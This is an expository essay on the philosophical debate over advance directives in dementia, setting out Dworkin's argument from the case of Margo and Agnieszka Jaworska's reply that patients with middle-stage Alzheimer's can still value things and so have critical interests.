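# Jaworska's argument that people with dementia keep the capacity to value

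## Margo's case and the question it raises

Dementia is a lasting loss of memory and other mental abilities, severe enough to disrupt everyday life. Milford (2025), in *Losing persons*, cites World Health Organization figures of more than 55 million people living with it and 10 million new cases a year. As dementia progresses, people lose the ability to make their own medical decisions, and somebody else has to decide for them. That person can consider what the patient wanted before the illness or what they seem to want now, and sometimes the two conflict. Philosophers have argued for decades about which should take priority. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, gave the problem its best-known form in his book *Life's Dominion* (1993), and the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska replied to him in 1999. Much of the debate has focused on one patient, Margo.

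### What Firlik saw and what Dworkin added

Andrew Firlik, later a neurosurgeon, met Margo while he was at medical school and wrote a short essay about her in 1991. She had Alzheimer's disease, and Milford gives her age as 55. According to Carter's (2022) retelling in *Advance Directives*, she painted the same picture every day. She appeared to read her mystery novel in random order and seemed unable to remember people's names. Firlik's first intuitions about such a life were bleak, but he found her "undeniably one of the happiest people I have known". He called her carefree and always cheerful, and wondered whether her problems never reached the part of her brain responsible for worry. He also asked what remains of a person who can no longer form new memories and is losing old ones.

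Dworkin asked his readers to suppose that Margo had signed a directive years earlier, when she was fully competent. In it, she refused treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's disease.

Accounts of this supposition differ on whether Margo also asks to be killed. In Milford's version, the same document asks that someone kill her as soon and as painlessly as possible. Porteri (2018), in *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients’ values and preferences*, has Margo asking for no treatment "or even" for death, which makes the killing a further supposition and a harder one to accept. The difference matters because someone could think that doctors should respect a refusal of antibiotics and still object to killing a cheerful woman because an old document requests it. Porteri's wording is probably the safer guide. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented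 Self*, had already offered examples of this sort as alternatives. A patient's living will might refuse expensive treatment, or it might give his property to charity so that nobody could spend it on his care. Carter leaves out the killing, and the simpler version is enough to raise the problem. Margo catches pneumonia, oral antibiotics would probably cure it, and she has refused them in advance.

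Margo's contentment is the only real element of this thought experiment. The directive is hypothetical, though it is easy to mistake for biography. *The Importance of Being Important* (2009), a discussion of Dworkin's chapter, introduces the problem with the words "It transpires that", which makes the directive sound like a discovered fact. We don't know from the case what the real Margo had wanted for herself, so it can't serve as evidence that people who dread dementia end up content with it.

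Firlik's observations also don't settle what Dworkin and Jaworska disagree about. Painting the same picture every day might be a pleasure for Margo, a habit, or something she thinks is worth doing and would be ashamed to do badly. His description fits all three, and to find out which was true we would have to know more about her than that she was happy.

### Alzheimer's disease and its middle stage

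*Taking Care* (2005), a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, defines Alzheimer's disease as a progressive degenerative disease of the brain that impairs memory and causes dementia. Alzheimer's is the most common form of dementia. *Navigating Dementia and Delirium* lists a decline in memory and in executive functions (roughly, the abilities used to plan and keep track of a task), as well as agitation, anxiety, depression, delusions and disturbed sleep, so many patients are very unlike Margo.

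Memory consists of several abilities, which don't all fail together. Short-term memory, in the everyday sense, covers what happened or what someone said a few minutes ago. Autobiographical memory is memory of one's own past. It includes episodic memory, which is the recall of particular events, such as one afternoon at the seaside, and knowledge of facts about one's life. A person can still know that they grew up by the sea after forgetting every afternoon they spent there. Memory for skills is another ability, and someone may still play the piano without remembering the lessons.

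Clinicians commonly speak of early, middle and late stages, though the decline is gradual and varies widely between patients. The ability to form new memories of events usually goes first. A woman in the early stage may ask the same question three times in a morning and still talk well about her childhood, and she can often still make most of her own decisions. By the middle stage she is confused much of the time. She loses track of dates and names, needs help with ordinary tasks, and begins to lose older memories as well. In the late stage she may not recognise her family, has little speech left and depends on other people for nearly everything. Porteri notes, however, that patients can keep artistic and creative skills until late in the disease, which fits Margo's daily painting.

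The dispute is mostly about the middle stage of dementia. Early on, a person who regrets her directive can usually revoke it, since she still understands what it means. Near the end, the conflict may disappear because the patient no longer shows any wish or attachment that could conflict with the directive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a patient between these stages. She still values her family ties, or still believes that helping others is good, but her short-term memory is deteriorating so fast that she can't work out how to act on either. Suppose she once valued independence above everything else, and so asked her doctors not to prolong her life if she developed Alzheimer's disease. She has since lost her commitment to independence but not her attachment to her family, which gives her a strong interest in staying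 alive.

The literature makes Margo's place on this scale sound clearer than it is. Dworkin wrote of "serious and permanent dementia", and Milford calls hers advanced. But Margo paints every day and reads a novel, in whatever order, so she is some distance from the end of the disease. Calling her dementia advanced doesn't settle what she can still care about.

### Capacity, directives and surrogates

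Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and make a particular decision, so a person can have it for some decisions but not others. In 1986 Dworkin gave the example of a patient who can't manage his complex business affairs but can understand the considerations relevant to whether he should stay at home or enter an institution. Dworkin distinguished this task-specific competence from a more general ability to direct one's life by a coherent set of values, and he based the right to autonomy on the general ability. Evidence that Margo can choose her own lunch, or even her own nursing home, would therefore not refute him.

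An advance directive is a set of instructions that a competent person leaves for decisions made after she loses decision-making capacity. The President's Council on Bioethics' *The Limited Wisdom of Advance Directives* (2005) distinguishes instruction directives, in which people state the treatments they want or refuse, from proxy directives, in which they name someone to decide for them. One document can include both. The Council adds that few Americans have completed any formal directive. A living will is a written instruction directive, and Dworkin's Margo has left one. A surrogate is anyone who decides for a person without capacity, whether the patient chose the surrogate or a relative stepped in.

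Surrogates can use two legal standards. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate tries to work out what the patient would have decided with her capacity intact. Under best interests, the surrogate asks what would be good for the patient, which in practice has often meant what a reasonable person would want in her situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the orthodox ordering is to honour a directive if there is one, use substituted judgment if there isn't, and turn to best interests only when nobody knows enough about the patient's earlier wishes.

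This ordering makes good sense for the patients whom lawyers first had in mind. Luis Kutner, the lawyer who described an early living will in 1969, worried about doctors keeping people in "a state of indefinite vegetated animation", the Council reports. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court considered the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a persistent vegetative state whose family wanted doctors to remove her respirator. The judges imagined her waking for a short, lucid interval, fully aware that she would soon sink back, and concluded that she could then have chosen to discontinue the respirator. Quinlan had no present wishes for this imagined choice to override, but Margo likes her life, and a surrogate who follows her directive has to act against that.

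### Three separate questions

What the surrogate should do about the antibiotics depends on what is good for Margo now, on whose decision respect for autonomy protects, and on whether she is the same individual who signed the document. *Eudaimonia and well-being*, a paper on the moral authority of directives in dementia, separates these issues, which other writers tend to treat as one. It credits Dworkin with setting the original terms of the debate.

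Whether the antibiotics are good for Margo depends on what we mean by her good. They would let her continue a life she enjoys, but Dworkin pointed out in 1986 that acting in the best interests of someone with dementia could mean making the rest of his life as pleasant as possible or making his life as a whole better. He imagined a patient who wants care that will make him a serious burden to his family, and he asked what to say if we also believe that people lead better lives when they are not such a burden. Giving this man what he wants might make his remaining years more comfortable but his life as a whole worse. Anyone who considers only Margo's comfort has therefore already chosen the first meaning over the second.

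Autonomy is a person's right to make decisions about her own life, including ones that are bad for her. Does it include the right to require that life-prolonging treatment be withheld from her later, even if by then she "pleads for it", as Dworkin put it? Carter reports two conflicting answers. One, which she attributes to Dan Brock, is to uphold the directive, because Margo made an autonomous choice while she still could. The other is that Margo is no longer the sort of being whose autonomy anyone must respect, so the only remaining question is what is good for her.

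A patient's earlier and present decisions conflict most clearly when the patient says what they want now. *That was just your life* gives the example of someone who leaves a do-not-resuscitate order and, after developing dementia, expresses a wish for treatment. Margo, as philosophers usually present her, is happy but doesn't ask for anything, and being happy isn't a way of deciding something. For anything about her present state to deserve the respect people normally give one another's choices, it would presumably have to be closer to a conviction about what matters than to a good mood.

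Some philosophers hold that dementia can destroy so much of a person's psychology that a new person takes the old one's place, in which case somebody else wrote Margo's directive. Dworkin rejected this view, but he said that if he was wrong, he would have to abandon many of his conclusions about the rights of people with dementia. The directive would then be paternalistic control over another person's care rather than an exercise of autonomy over one's own.

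But agreeing that Margo is one individual throughout does not settle what the surrogate should do. As Porteri points out, the same woman can have interests now that conflict with those she had before her illness. Milford's account shows how easy it is to confuse the question of identity with the question of interests. He says that Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar and Dworkin's best-known early critic, sets the directive aside because Margo may have become a different person. Yet in the passage he quotes, Dresser describes what "subscribers to this view of personal identity can argue", without quite arguing it herself. Porteri credits her with an argument that does not require Margo to be a new person, which is that surrogates should assess a patient's present interests because honouring her past preferences could seriously harm her.

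"Earlier self" and "present self" are shorthand for an individual before and after the loss of memory or capacity, and they don't imply that there are two persons. Dworkin thought there was only one, and Jaworska's reply does not depend on denying it. She asks whether to give priority to the preferences and attitudes that a patient held before dementia or to follow the patient's present preferences. The Diversity Reading List, a catalogue of philosophy texts for teaching, quotes this question from her paper.

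Dworkin argues that a person with serious dementia can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so the wishes she recorded before she lost that ability should govern her care. Jaworska argues that many such patients still hold values, and that these values give their present wishes authority over how others treat them.

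## Dworkin's case for following the earlier wishes

In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin argued that Margo's autonomy and her welfare both favour following the directive. Her case looks like a conflict between two duties, because respect for her choices seems to favour the directive and concern for her welfare seems to favour the antibiotics. Dworkin had worked out the argument about autonomy in his 1986 article, and he kept its main claim in the book. *Precedent Autonomy* (1999), a paper on life-sustaining treatment in dementia, quotes a sentence from the book that repeats the article's conclusion almost word for word.

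### Why respect a choice that is bad for the chooser?

Dworkin begins by asking why competent adults should be free to make choices that seem bad for them, because the answer will determine whether people with dementia may make such choices too. Competent adults may smoke and make foolish investments. A Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids blood transfusions, may refuse blood that would save his life, and a patient may choose to die soon rather than lose both legs. Dworkin sets aside cases in which being overruled would agitate a patient so much that giving way is kinder. The hard cases are those in which overruling the patient would be better for him, all things considered.

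One common justification for respecting autonomy is that each person usually knows his own interests better than anyone else does. Others who think they know better are mostly wrong, so a general rule against interfering does more for everyone's welfare than deciding case by case. Dworkin calls this the evidentiary view. On this view, people with serious dementia have no right to autonomy, because someone who can no longer follow an argument is unlikely to judge his own interests as well as his doctors do. And if his wishes reverse from one lucid spell to the next, he can't be right about his interests each time.

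Dworkin argues that the point of autonomy can't be to protect the chooser's welfare, because we think nobody may stop people from acting against what they themselves take to be their interests. For example, many smokers agree that smoking is bad for them, wish they didn't smoke, and smoke anyway. Another person might turn down treatment he knows he needs so that others can have it.

Carter presents this as an empirical objection: persistent smokers show that people without dementia often don't know what is best for them either. Dworkin's 1986 argument is stronger. A few bad judges wouldn't refute a claim about what people generally know. But a smoker who admits he is harming himself is judging his interests correctly, so our reason for leaving him alone can't be that he knows better than we do. A defender of the evidentiary view could still reply that a rule without exceptions is safer than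 one that lets officials look for them, a reply Dworkin doesn't discuss.

Rejecting the evidentiary view also creates a problem for Dworkin. If the right to autonomy does not depend on people knowing their own interests best, the fact that Margo would often be wrong about hers is no longer a reason to overrule her. Dworkin concedes that, for all he has said so far, people with dementia might have a right to autonomy. He therefore needs a different account of what the right is for.

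### The integrity view

Dworkin instead defends the integrity view of autonomy, on which we respect people's choices because doing so makes each of us responsible for shaping a life by our own character and convictions. In his phrase, it lets us "lead our own lives rather than being led along them". A single decision matters because of its place in the life someone is trying to live. The patient who prefers death to amputation may be mistaken about his welfare, but it is still up to him to decide what sort of life his will be.

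Dworkin acknowledges that real lives are less coherent than this suggests. Some people are fanatical about their health but still smoke. He answers that the right to autonomy protects the capacity to live with integrity, so people have the right even if they use that capacity badly or largely waste it. On his view, people who lack the capacity don't have the right.

Dworkin proposes a rough test for someone with mild dementia. If her choices are fairly stable, fit the general character of her earlier life and are no more inconsistent than other people's, she is still in charge of her life. If they systematically contradict one another or reflect no coherent character, she has presumably lost the capacity to direct it, however firmly she expresses them. He adds, with a "perhaps", that choices radically out of line with her previous values might also show this loss. He was right to hesitate,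 because nobody thinks a religious convert loses her autonomy, though she too breaks with her previous values. If such a break were enough, a patient who came to care about something new would lose the right to decide because of the same change that put her at odds with her directive.

Dworkin distinguishes the general capacity for autonomy from competence at particular tasks, and he thinks this capacity has to last. He considers a patient who sometimes seems to take command of his life, relapses, and becomes lucid again much later with quite different wishes. He says it would be a mistake to credit this man with autonomy "periodically", because autonomy presupposes the ability to give structure to a continuing life. On this view, even a sincere conviction wouldn't show that ability if it lasted only an afternoon.

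A patient without the capacity still has a right to beneficence, which means having others decide in his best interests. His likes and dislikes can help show what those interests are, but he no longer has the right to decide against them. In *Life's Dominion*, as Carter quotes it, Dworkin says it is "no kindness" to let someone harm himself for the sake of protecting a capacity he doesn't have.

The book also describes the capacity more briefly. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on directives, Jaworska reports this description as the ability to act from a real preference, character or conviction, or from "a sense of self". This sounds considerably less demanding than the ability to see each decision within a whole life organised around one coherent conception, since somebody could act from conviction without having such a conception. Dworkin seems to have meant both descriptions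 to apply to the same people, but it isn't obvious that they do.

### Precedent autonomy and the Jehovah's Witness

So far the argument shows only that autonomy gives Margo no right to have her present choices respected, not that anyone must follow her earlier ones. For that, Dworkin needs a further principle, precedent autonomy, which entitles a person to have the decisions she made while competent followed after she loses competence.

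The two accounts of autonomy also differ on living wills. Dworkin points out that the evidentiary view gives them little support, because people are poor judges of what will be good for them in circumstances they have never faced and with desires they don't yet have. The integrity view supports them strongly, since someone who signs a living will about dementia is judging the overall shape of her life. If she is anxious that doctors might prolong it, that is because she thinks the extra years would compromise the character of the whole.

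One objection is that the right to autonomy may only cover what a person decides now, since competent people change their minds constantly and nobody holds them to what they said last year. Dworkin tests this with a Jehovah's Witness who foresees that he may weaken, and so signs a formal document telling doctors to refuse him blood even if he asks for it. He is like Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

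In the first variant, the man is competent when the moment comes. He needs blood or he will die, his nerve fails and he pleads for it. Dworkin thinks that respect for autonomy doesn't require the doctors to ignore his plea, and few people would disagree. But there are two possible explanations of why the plea defeats the document:

- The document was only ever evidence of what the man wants now, and his plea is better evidence. If so, precedent autonomy is an illusion.
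- The plea is a fresh exercise of autonomy by a man still in charge of his life. If so, a past decision has a force of its own until the person uses the same capacity to cancel it.

Dworkin separates the explanations by changing the case so that the accident that makes the transfusion necessary also deranges the man, and he demands blood while deranged. If his document were only evidence of his present wishes, giving him the blood couldn't violate his autonomy, because he plainly wants it. But giving it does violate his autonomy if the document stands until a fresh exercise of autonomy cancels it.

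Dworkin now supposes the doctors are confident that if they give the man a transfusion, he will regain his competence and be appalled, since he believes a transfusion is much worse for him than death. Dworkin says they would then violate his autonomy by giving him blood while he is deranged. They can't justify withholding it by saying that he still objects deep down, as we can say of a sleeping patient, because he is awake and demanding the transfusion. They must be assuming that he lacks the capacity needed for his demand to cancel his earlier decision.

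Dworkin argues that expected regret can't explain why the doctors should give blood to the competent man but not to the deranged one. Suppose the competent man pleads for blood because he finds, at that moment, that he wants to live, and the doctors are confident that he will be appalled tomorrow. Dworkin would still give him the blood, even though both men would regret a transfusion. He thinks the deranged man's expected regret matters only because it confirms that the man hadn't changed his mind while he was still able to.

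This comparison holds regret constant and varies capacity, so it shows that capacity matters. But it doesn't settle Margo's case, because she will never recover and so will never be appalled at having had the antibiotics. Someone could accept both of Dworkin's verdicts and explain them by saying that doctors should withhold blood from the deranged man because a competent man will soon have to live with what they did. On that explanation, regret isn't enough by itself but is still part of the reason, so the verdicts don't support withholding treatment from a patient with no competent life ahead of her. Dworkin needs a verdict on a deranged man who will never recover, and who would live on happily after the transfusion with no memory of his faith. Intuitions about him are much less firm, probably because he is so much like Margo.

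The same limit applies to a comparison Carter offers on Dworkin's behalf, between dementia and a powerful hallucinogenic drug, because the drug wears off and dementia generally doesn't. A person on the drug might announce values quite unlike her usual ones, and she wouldn't want anyone to hold her to them afterwards. It is natural to say that those values weren't really hers, and we might say the same of values expressed in dementia, since it alters the mind too.

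The argument also assumes, as Dworkin admits in a note, that the competent man's loss of nerve is an autonomous choice. Dworkin says it would be a serious mistake to confuse someone who has the capacity to live by his convictions but fails to use it with someone who has lost the capacity. Without this assumption, the competent man's plea couldn't cancel his document either, and Dworkin would have to accept letting him die.

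Dworkin accepts that his conclusion is "austere". If a patient with serious dementia pleads for life-prolonging treatment that he once refused in a formal document, Dworkin holds that the patient's right to autonomy requires others to refuse him. He stops short of saying that they should, since they may be unable to, may think it inhumane to refuse anyone who begs to live, or may have other good reasons to treat him. But he argues that these reasons go against the patient's autonomy, and that anyone who acts on them should not claim to be respecting it.

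Precedent autonomy also doesn't apply to the great majority of people with dementia, because it requires an actual decision made with something like the present circumstances in mind, and they have never made one. In a Massachusetts case of 1980, a family persuaded a judge to end a patient's care partly by arguing that he had been a vital man who loved physical activity and so would not have wanted to go on living without it. Dworkin says this reasoning doesn't appeal to precedent autonomy, because the integrity view protects a person's ability to shape his own life, and here other people are completing it for him in the style they think fits. For the same reason, the choice that the judges imagined for Karen Ann Quinlan doesn't count as an exercise of precedent autonomy. Such guesses can still help to show what is in a patient's best interests.

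### Experiential and critical interests

Someone could accept all this and still think the doctors would be harming Margo. Dworkin's argument about well-being is meant to show that they wouldn't be.

Dworkin's case starts from a distinction between two kinds of interests. Experiential interests are in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. They cover the things people do, in Dworkin's words (quoted by Carter), "because we like the experience of doing them". Critical interests are in what a person judges to make a life good, whether or not she ever feels them fulfilled. In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, Hawkins (2014) gives the example of a young man who wants to be a teacher because he thinks teaching is a noble profession and suits his temperament. He may also enjoy teaching, but that isn't why he thinks it will make his life better.

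Franklin-Hall (2024) explains in *Remaining True to Ourselves* that critical interests have an objective and a subjective side. They look objective to the person who has them. People who want close friendships, knowledge or some achievement usually want them because they think these things are worth having, and they think they could be wrong about that. But someone trying to benefit another person also has to consider what that person values, because Dworkin holds that value "cannot be poured into a life from the outside". Unless a person endorses something at some level, it cannot make their life better in the critical sense, except by being useful for something else. Franklin-Hall calls this the endorsement thesis.

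According to the thesis, what a person endorses is good for her only if it also has some real value. Franklin-Hall imagines someone who cares about achievement and hardly at all about family. His life might have gone better if he had cared more about family, but given what he does care about, achievement is what will improve it. Dworkin also thinks that living by one's own convictions has value, even if they aren't the best ones. A surrogate who replaces a patient's convictions with better ones would therefore destroy part of what made her life good.

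Dworkin argues that Margo's earlier convictions still count, even though she no longer holds them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his reasoning with two examples. A woman who loved dolls as a child gains nothing from a doll today if she would no longer enjoy it, because an experiential interest lapses when the experience is no longer possible. But if a sailor cared about preserving his beautiful wooden boat, it makes sense to look after it for his sake even after he dies, because critical interests can be satisfied later and without the person's knowledge. Since Margo is still the individual who formed her critical interests, Dworkin regards them as her interests today, and as her most important ones, although she can no longer understand them.

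Hawkins points out that philosophers who think a satisfied desire can benefit someone who never feels satisfied usually argue from people who never find out, such as the sailor, who won't object to anything that happens to his boat. She contrasts him with a patient with dementia she calls Rupina, who is content, has told her caregivers that she is afraid of dying, and would notice if they left her pneumonia untreated. Dworkin would give Rupina's distress some weight but would say that satisfying her old desire could still be best for her. That is much harder to believe about Rupina than about the sailor, even if the same principle covers both.

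### A view of one's whole life

People often revise their critical interests. A woman who was certain that her life would be worthless without her career can retire and be glad to find she was wrong. Margo once thought that life with dementia wasn't worth prolonging, but now she has dementia and enjoys her life. Dworkin needs to explain why this isn't a change of mind too.

Dworkin answers that critical interests are judgements about a life as a whole, which Margo can no longer make. In a passage that Hawkins quotes, he says that a patient at this stage has no sense of "a whole life, a past joined to a future" that she could evaluate. He concludes, in words Carter quotes, that Margo has "no contemporary opinion" about her critical interests. The retired woman compared two ways of living and changed her verdict. Margo's cheerfulness, however strong, belongs with her experiential interests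 and can't reverse a judgement of a kind she can no longer make. Her last opinion about her critical interests is therefore the one in the directive.

The endorsement thesis requires the value in Margo's life to come from Margo, but it doesn't specify when she must endorse it. Her present view could therefore count against an early death, since she doesn't endorse one now. Dworkin can reply that she did endorse it during the only years in which she could form a view. Her earlier view gets its priority from the requirement of a sense of one's whole life, so the argument depends mostly on that requirement.

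From this point the conclusion follows quickly. Dworkin thinks that critical interests matter more to how well a life goes than experiential ones do. Margo judged that years of dementia would make her life worse as a whole, so her surrogate does best by her in declining the antibiotics, and she loses only pleasures that count for less. Hawkins adds a condition that Dworkin leaves unstated: the judgement in the directive has to be reasonably informed, and free of the flaws that ignorance or passing panic would produce. (She also rejects the whole practice of asking what would improve a life considered as one object.)

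The agreement between Dworkin's two arguments supports his conclusion less than it appears to. Carter suggests that they agree because both are tacitly about which decision best reflects Margo's authentic self. This seems right, since in both arguments her present attitudes lose their authority because she can no longer see her life as a whole. An error about that would therefore weaken both arguments.

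Both can also be called threshold views, on which only a person's present attitudes have authority until she loses a certain capacity, and her earlier attitudes have it after that. Franklin-Hall calls this the Status Model. Dworkin sets the threshold high, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that merely losing decision-making capacity isn't enough to fall below it. It is less clear which real patients do fall below it. Hawkins notes that Dworkin says he will discuss only the end stage of Alzheimer's disease, while the patients he describes seem to be in the middle stage. If he had kept to the end stage, his claim about lost capacities would be easy to accept, but it wouldn't apply to a woman who paints every day.

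### The premises, and the two that Jaworska denies

Set out in full, the argument from autonomy needs four premises:

1. We respect people's choices so that they can shape their lives by their own character and convictions, and not because they know best.
2. A competent decision stands until the person cancels it while she still has the capacity for autonomy.
3. Margo has lost that capacity. **(Jaworska denies this.)**
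4. While she had it, she made a decision about her present circumstances and never withdrew it.

The argument from well-being needs another four:

5. Critical interests matter more to a person's good than experiential ones.
6. Satisfying a critical interest can benefit someone who doesn't feel the benefit and no longer remembers the interest.
7. Margo can't form critical interests now, because she has no view of her life as a whole. **(Jaworska denies this.)**
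8. Dying of the pneumonia would serve the critical interests that she formed earlier.

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, finds most of Dworkin's ideas well founded but challenges one crucial premise in each of his arguments. She can therefore grant that autonomy is about living by one's convictions, and that critical interests outrank pleasures, and still reject his conclusions about patients like Margo.

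Both arguments also assume that Margo is the same person who signed the directive, so many of Dworkin's conclusions depend, as he admits, on identity surviving dementia. If it didn't, the critical interests in the directive would belong to someone who no longer exists. Dworkin says he defends the survival of identity elsewhere. Jaworska has no reason to dispute this assumption, because she too would have surrogates turn to a patient's earlier values once the patient can no longer value anything, and those values have to be the patient's own.

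## Jaworska's case that valuing survives without a view of one's whole life

Dworkin's argument from well-being depends on the claim that Margo can no longer form critical interests because she can't see her life as a whole. People in the middle stage of Alzheimer's may well have lost the ability to see their lives this way, but Jaworska thinks they can have critical interests without it. In her introduction, she says she will trace how Dworkin's argument comes to require this ability and then develop a different account of the capacity that critical interests require.

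On her account, this is the capacity to value. The argument has five steps:

1. To value something is to judge it good or worthwhile, which is more than wanting it.
2. A person can make such judgments without a view of her life as a whole.
3. Many people in the middle stage of Alzheimer's still make them.
4. A person has a critical interest in what she values.
5. While a person still has values, what is good for her depends on those values and not on the ones she used to have.

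If Jaworska showed only that these patients can still have critical interests, Dworkin would be wrong about what they can do, but a surrogate still wouldn't know whether to give Margo the antibiotics. The last step of her argument is meant to answer that question, and it is the hardest to defend.

### Valuing and wanting

People want many things without thinking them good. A man who wants a second biscuit may have nothing to say in its favour except that he wants it. If the craving passes, he won't think he has overlooked anything important.

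Franklin-Hall, summarising the 1999 paper, describes several ways in which valuing is different. Someone who values a thing can say something about what makes it good or worthwhile. She also recognises that better reasons could, in principle, lead her to revise her judgment. Her values usually affect what makes her proud or ashamed, because she treats them as standards she has to live up to.

A woman with dementia might value hospitality. When a visitor arrives, she insists on making tea, and if asked why, she says that he has come a long way and ought to feel welcome. If her daughter points out that he is tired and would rather sit quietly, she can see that this is a reason to stop fussing. If she later finds out that he left without being offered anything, she is ashamed. Someone who saw only the tea-making could not tell her apart from a woman who makes tea for every visitor because she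 likes the ritual or has done it for sixty years.

The definition doesn't require much. "Some account" can be a single sentence, and a person can recognise that she could be wrong without having a theory of how she would find out. The connection with pride and shame is only typical, so a patient who never seems proud of anything might still have values. But the definition does require a judgment that the person can express somehow, and Alzheimer's damages language too. A patient who has lost most of her speech may still believe that her grandchildren matter but be unable to convey what is good about them. Jaworska later lowered the threshold from valuing to caring, which doesn't require such judgments.

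We don't know whether Margo values painting, but she probably does if she can explain what she is trying to get right in a picture, can admit that today's went wrong, and minds when someone hangs it upside down.

### Why a value needn't concern a whole life

Jaworska thinks a person can have critical interests without an idea of their life as a whole, even though these interests concern what makes a life good. According to Franklin-Hall, she argues that valuing can consist of local judgments about what seems right for us, here and now.

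The hospitable woman's judgment is local in this sense, and none of the marks of valuing requires her to survey her life. Her reason for making tea is a fact about the visitor, which she can understand without knowing what year it is or whether she ever had a career. Her daughter's correction also concerns the visitor. Her shame is about herself, but it concerns what she has just failed to do, and she can feel it without placing the afternoon in the story of her life.

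People without dementia also hold most of their values without a view of their whole life. A father who leaves work early for a school play thinks he ought to be there and that missing it would be a failure on his part. He may never have asked what sort of life is best for him. If critical interests came only from judgments about whole lives, his interest in being at the play would have to be experiential. But it isn't, because he would go even if he expected to be bored.

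Dworkin could reply that the father can consider his life as a whole if asked, and that, as with autonomy, the ability matters whether or not he uses it. But it is hard to see why an ability he never uses should make the school play matter to him in the way it does. It matters because he thinks it is worth being there, and a patient with dementia can think the same about a visit from her son. The reply is more plausible as a claim about which judgments should take priority when they conflict, a dispute that comes up again with the last step.

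A patient can also keep making the same judgment for years, even if it concerns only the here and now. The patient who values her family may forget this morning's visit by lunchtime but still judge that seeing her family is important whenever the subject comes up. Dworkin refuses to credit a patient with autonomy for a conviction that comes and goes. A surrogate could answer him by pointing to a judgment that the patient reaches repeatedly, without remembering that she has reached it before.

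Jaworska doesn't specify how long a value has to last, so her definition leaves open whether a patient whose judgments last only a few minutes can still value. Franklin-Hall suggests that critical interests may have to structure some significant part of a person's life, which would exclude passing judgments. But he adds that people can also benefit from good things more briefly, in ways that go beyond pleasant experience. If he is right, Dworkin's two kinds of interests don't cover every way a person can benefit. For example, a patient who is struck for a moment by the beauty of a piece of music has gained more than a pleasant sensation, even if it isn't part of any project of hers.

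It is unclear whether Jaworska thinks patients can form new values or only keep old ones. She disputes the claim that they can no longer generate critical interests, which sounds like the stronger position, that they can form new values. Hawkins, citing the same paper, describes her own patient Rupina as someone who still has the capacity to value "even if she no longer generates new values". The two descriptions are compatible if an old value can produce a new interest. For example, a woman who has always valued her family gains an interest in knowing a grandson born after she signed her directive. If so, Jaworska doesn't need to claim that people with dementia acquire new convictions, which would be much harder to show.

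### The patients

This argument would be of little use if nobody with Alzheimer's had such judgments, so Jaworska turns to examples of patients. She takes some of her material from Steven Sabat, a psychologist who spent years talking with people who had the disease. She would have learned much less from standard tests. Sabat points out that the MMSE, a short, widely used test of orientation, memory and similar abilities, doesn't measure social cognition, which is how people understand and respond to one another. He has also argued that a patient's scores are almost no guide to what she can do in conversation, and that a clinical setting can itself make people perform badly.

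One woman Jaworska discusses took part in Alzheimer's research. She couldn't name the day of the week, the month or the year, and had trouble finding her way around her day centre. When her participation came up, she said she could of course have refused, but if she could help herself and other people, she would.

The remark fits Jaworska's definition well. The woman's reason is about what makes research worth helping with, not about enjoying it, and she knows that she had a choice. Nothing in her answer depends on remembering earlier sessions or seeing how the research fits into her life as a whole. She may have been repeating a polite phrase she had used all her life, as people with dementia often can. But such a phrase would fit a question about research so exactly only by luck, and the simpler explanation is that she meant it.

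Another of Jaworska's examples, Mrs. Rogoff, also concerns pride. Packard (2023) retells her story in *Marginal Agents*. Mrs. Rogoff had been an excellent cook, and after developing dementia in her early eighties she still cared a great deal about her reputation for cooking. She became upset and agitated whenever her housekeeper, Fran, took over the kitchen, so Fran found small kitchen tasks for her to do. Packard thinks that losing the kitchen threatened part of Mrs. Rogoff's identity, and that missing a favourite television programme wouldn't have hurt her in the same way.

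That reading is plausible, but agitation is a common symptom of dementia, and Mrs. Rogoff might have been upset because someone had broken her routine. A woman used to spending her mornings at the stove might object to being moved even if she didn't care how the food turned out, and small tasks would then help by restoring part of the routine. It would be stronger evidence for that reading if she minded a badly seasoned soup or was embarrassed to serve it. What she cared about also depended partly on her past, since to be proud of her reputation she had to know that she had one. But she could know this without remembering any particular dinner, and certainly without a view of her life as a whole.

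Sabat advises people to consider the wider context of such behaviour and to distinguish "irrational hostility" from "righteous indignation", rather than interpret it by the diagnosis of Alzheimer's alone. This is good advice, since people would listen to a cook without the disease who lost her temper over the same treatment. But if caregivers took it so far that they read every outburst as the defence of a value, no outburst could count as evidence that a patient had stopped valuing anything.

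The two examples, as retold, also leave part of the definition unsupported. The research volunteer gives a reason, and Mrs. Rogoff shows something like wounded pride, but neither is shown recognising that she might be mistaken. This is probably the hardest mark of valuing to observe in anyone. Most people reveal it only when someone argues with them, and families tend not to argue with a confused relative about whether cooking well is important. Gentle disagreement would be worth trying before concluding that a patient merely wants something.

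Franklin-Hall refers readers to Sabat's transcribed conversations for "independent confirmation" that even simple values let people act from a sense of self. But Jaworska had already used Sabat's research, so the conversations are not fully independent evidence. A few well-chosen cases can refute the claim that nobody at this stage can value anything, but they don't show how many patients are like the research volunteer. Later studies have approached that question more systematically.

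### The argument from neuroscience

The 1999 paper opens with an epigraph from the Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria, who wrote that "[a] man does not consist of memory alone". Luria adds that he also has feeling, will and "moral being", and that others may still be able to reach him through these. Jaworska draws on neuroscience as well as on patients in her reply to Dworkin, and her argument starts from which parts of the brain Alzheimer's damages early.

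The disease typically begins in the hippocampus and nearby structures, and spreads to other regions later. The brain needs the hippocampus to form lasting memories of facts and events. When it fails, a person can still follow a conversation and respond sensibly, but she can't add the conversation to what she knows about her life. Her grasp of her life as a continuing whole is therefore among the first things to suffer. But the hippocampus isn't responsible for judging that something is worth doing, or for feeling proud or ashamed of how one has done it. Damage there needn't remove the capacity to value, so we should expect some patients to keep that capacity after they can no longer grasp their life as a whole.

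The conversations are easier to believe if the disease damages memory for events well before it damages everything else. A research volunteer who doesn't know the month could then still say why research is worth helping with. A sceptic who thought the mind broke down evenly might instead suspect that her answer was a leftover fragment.

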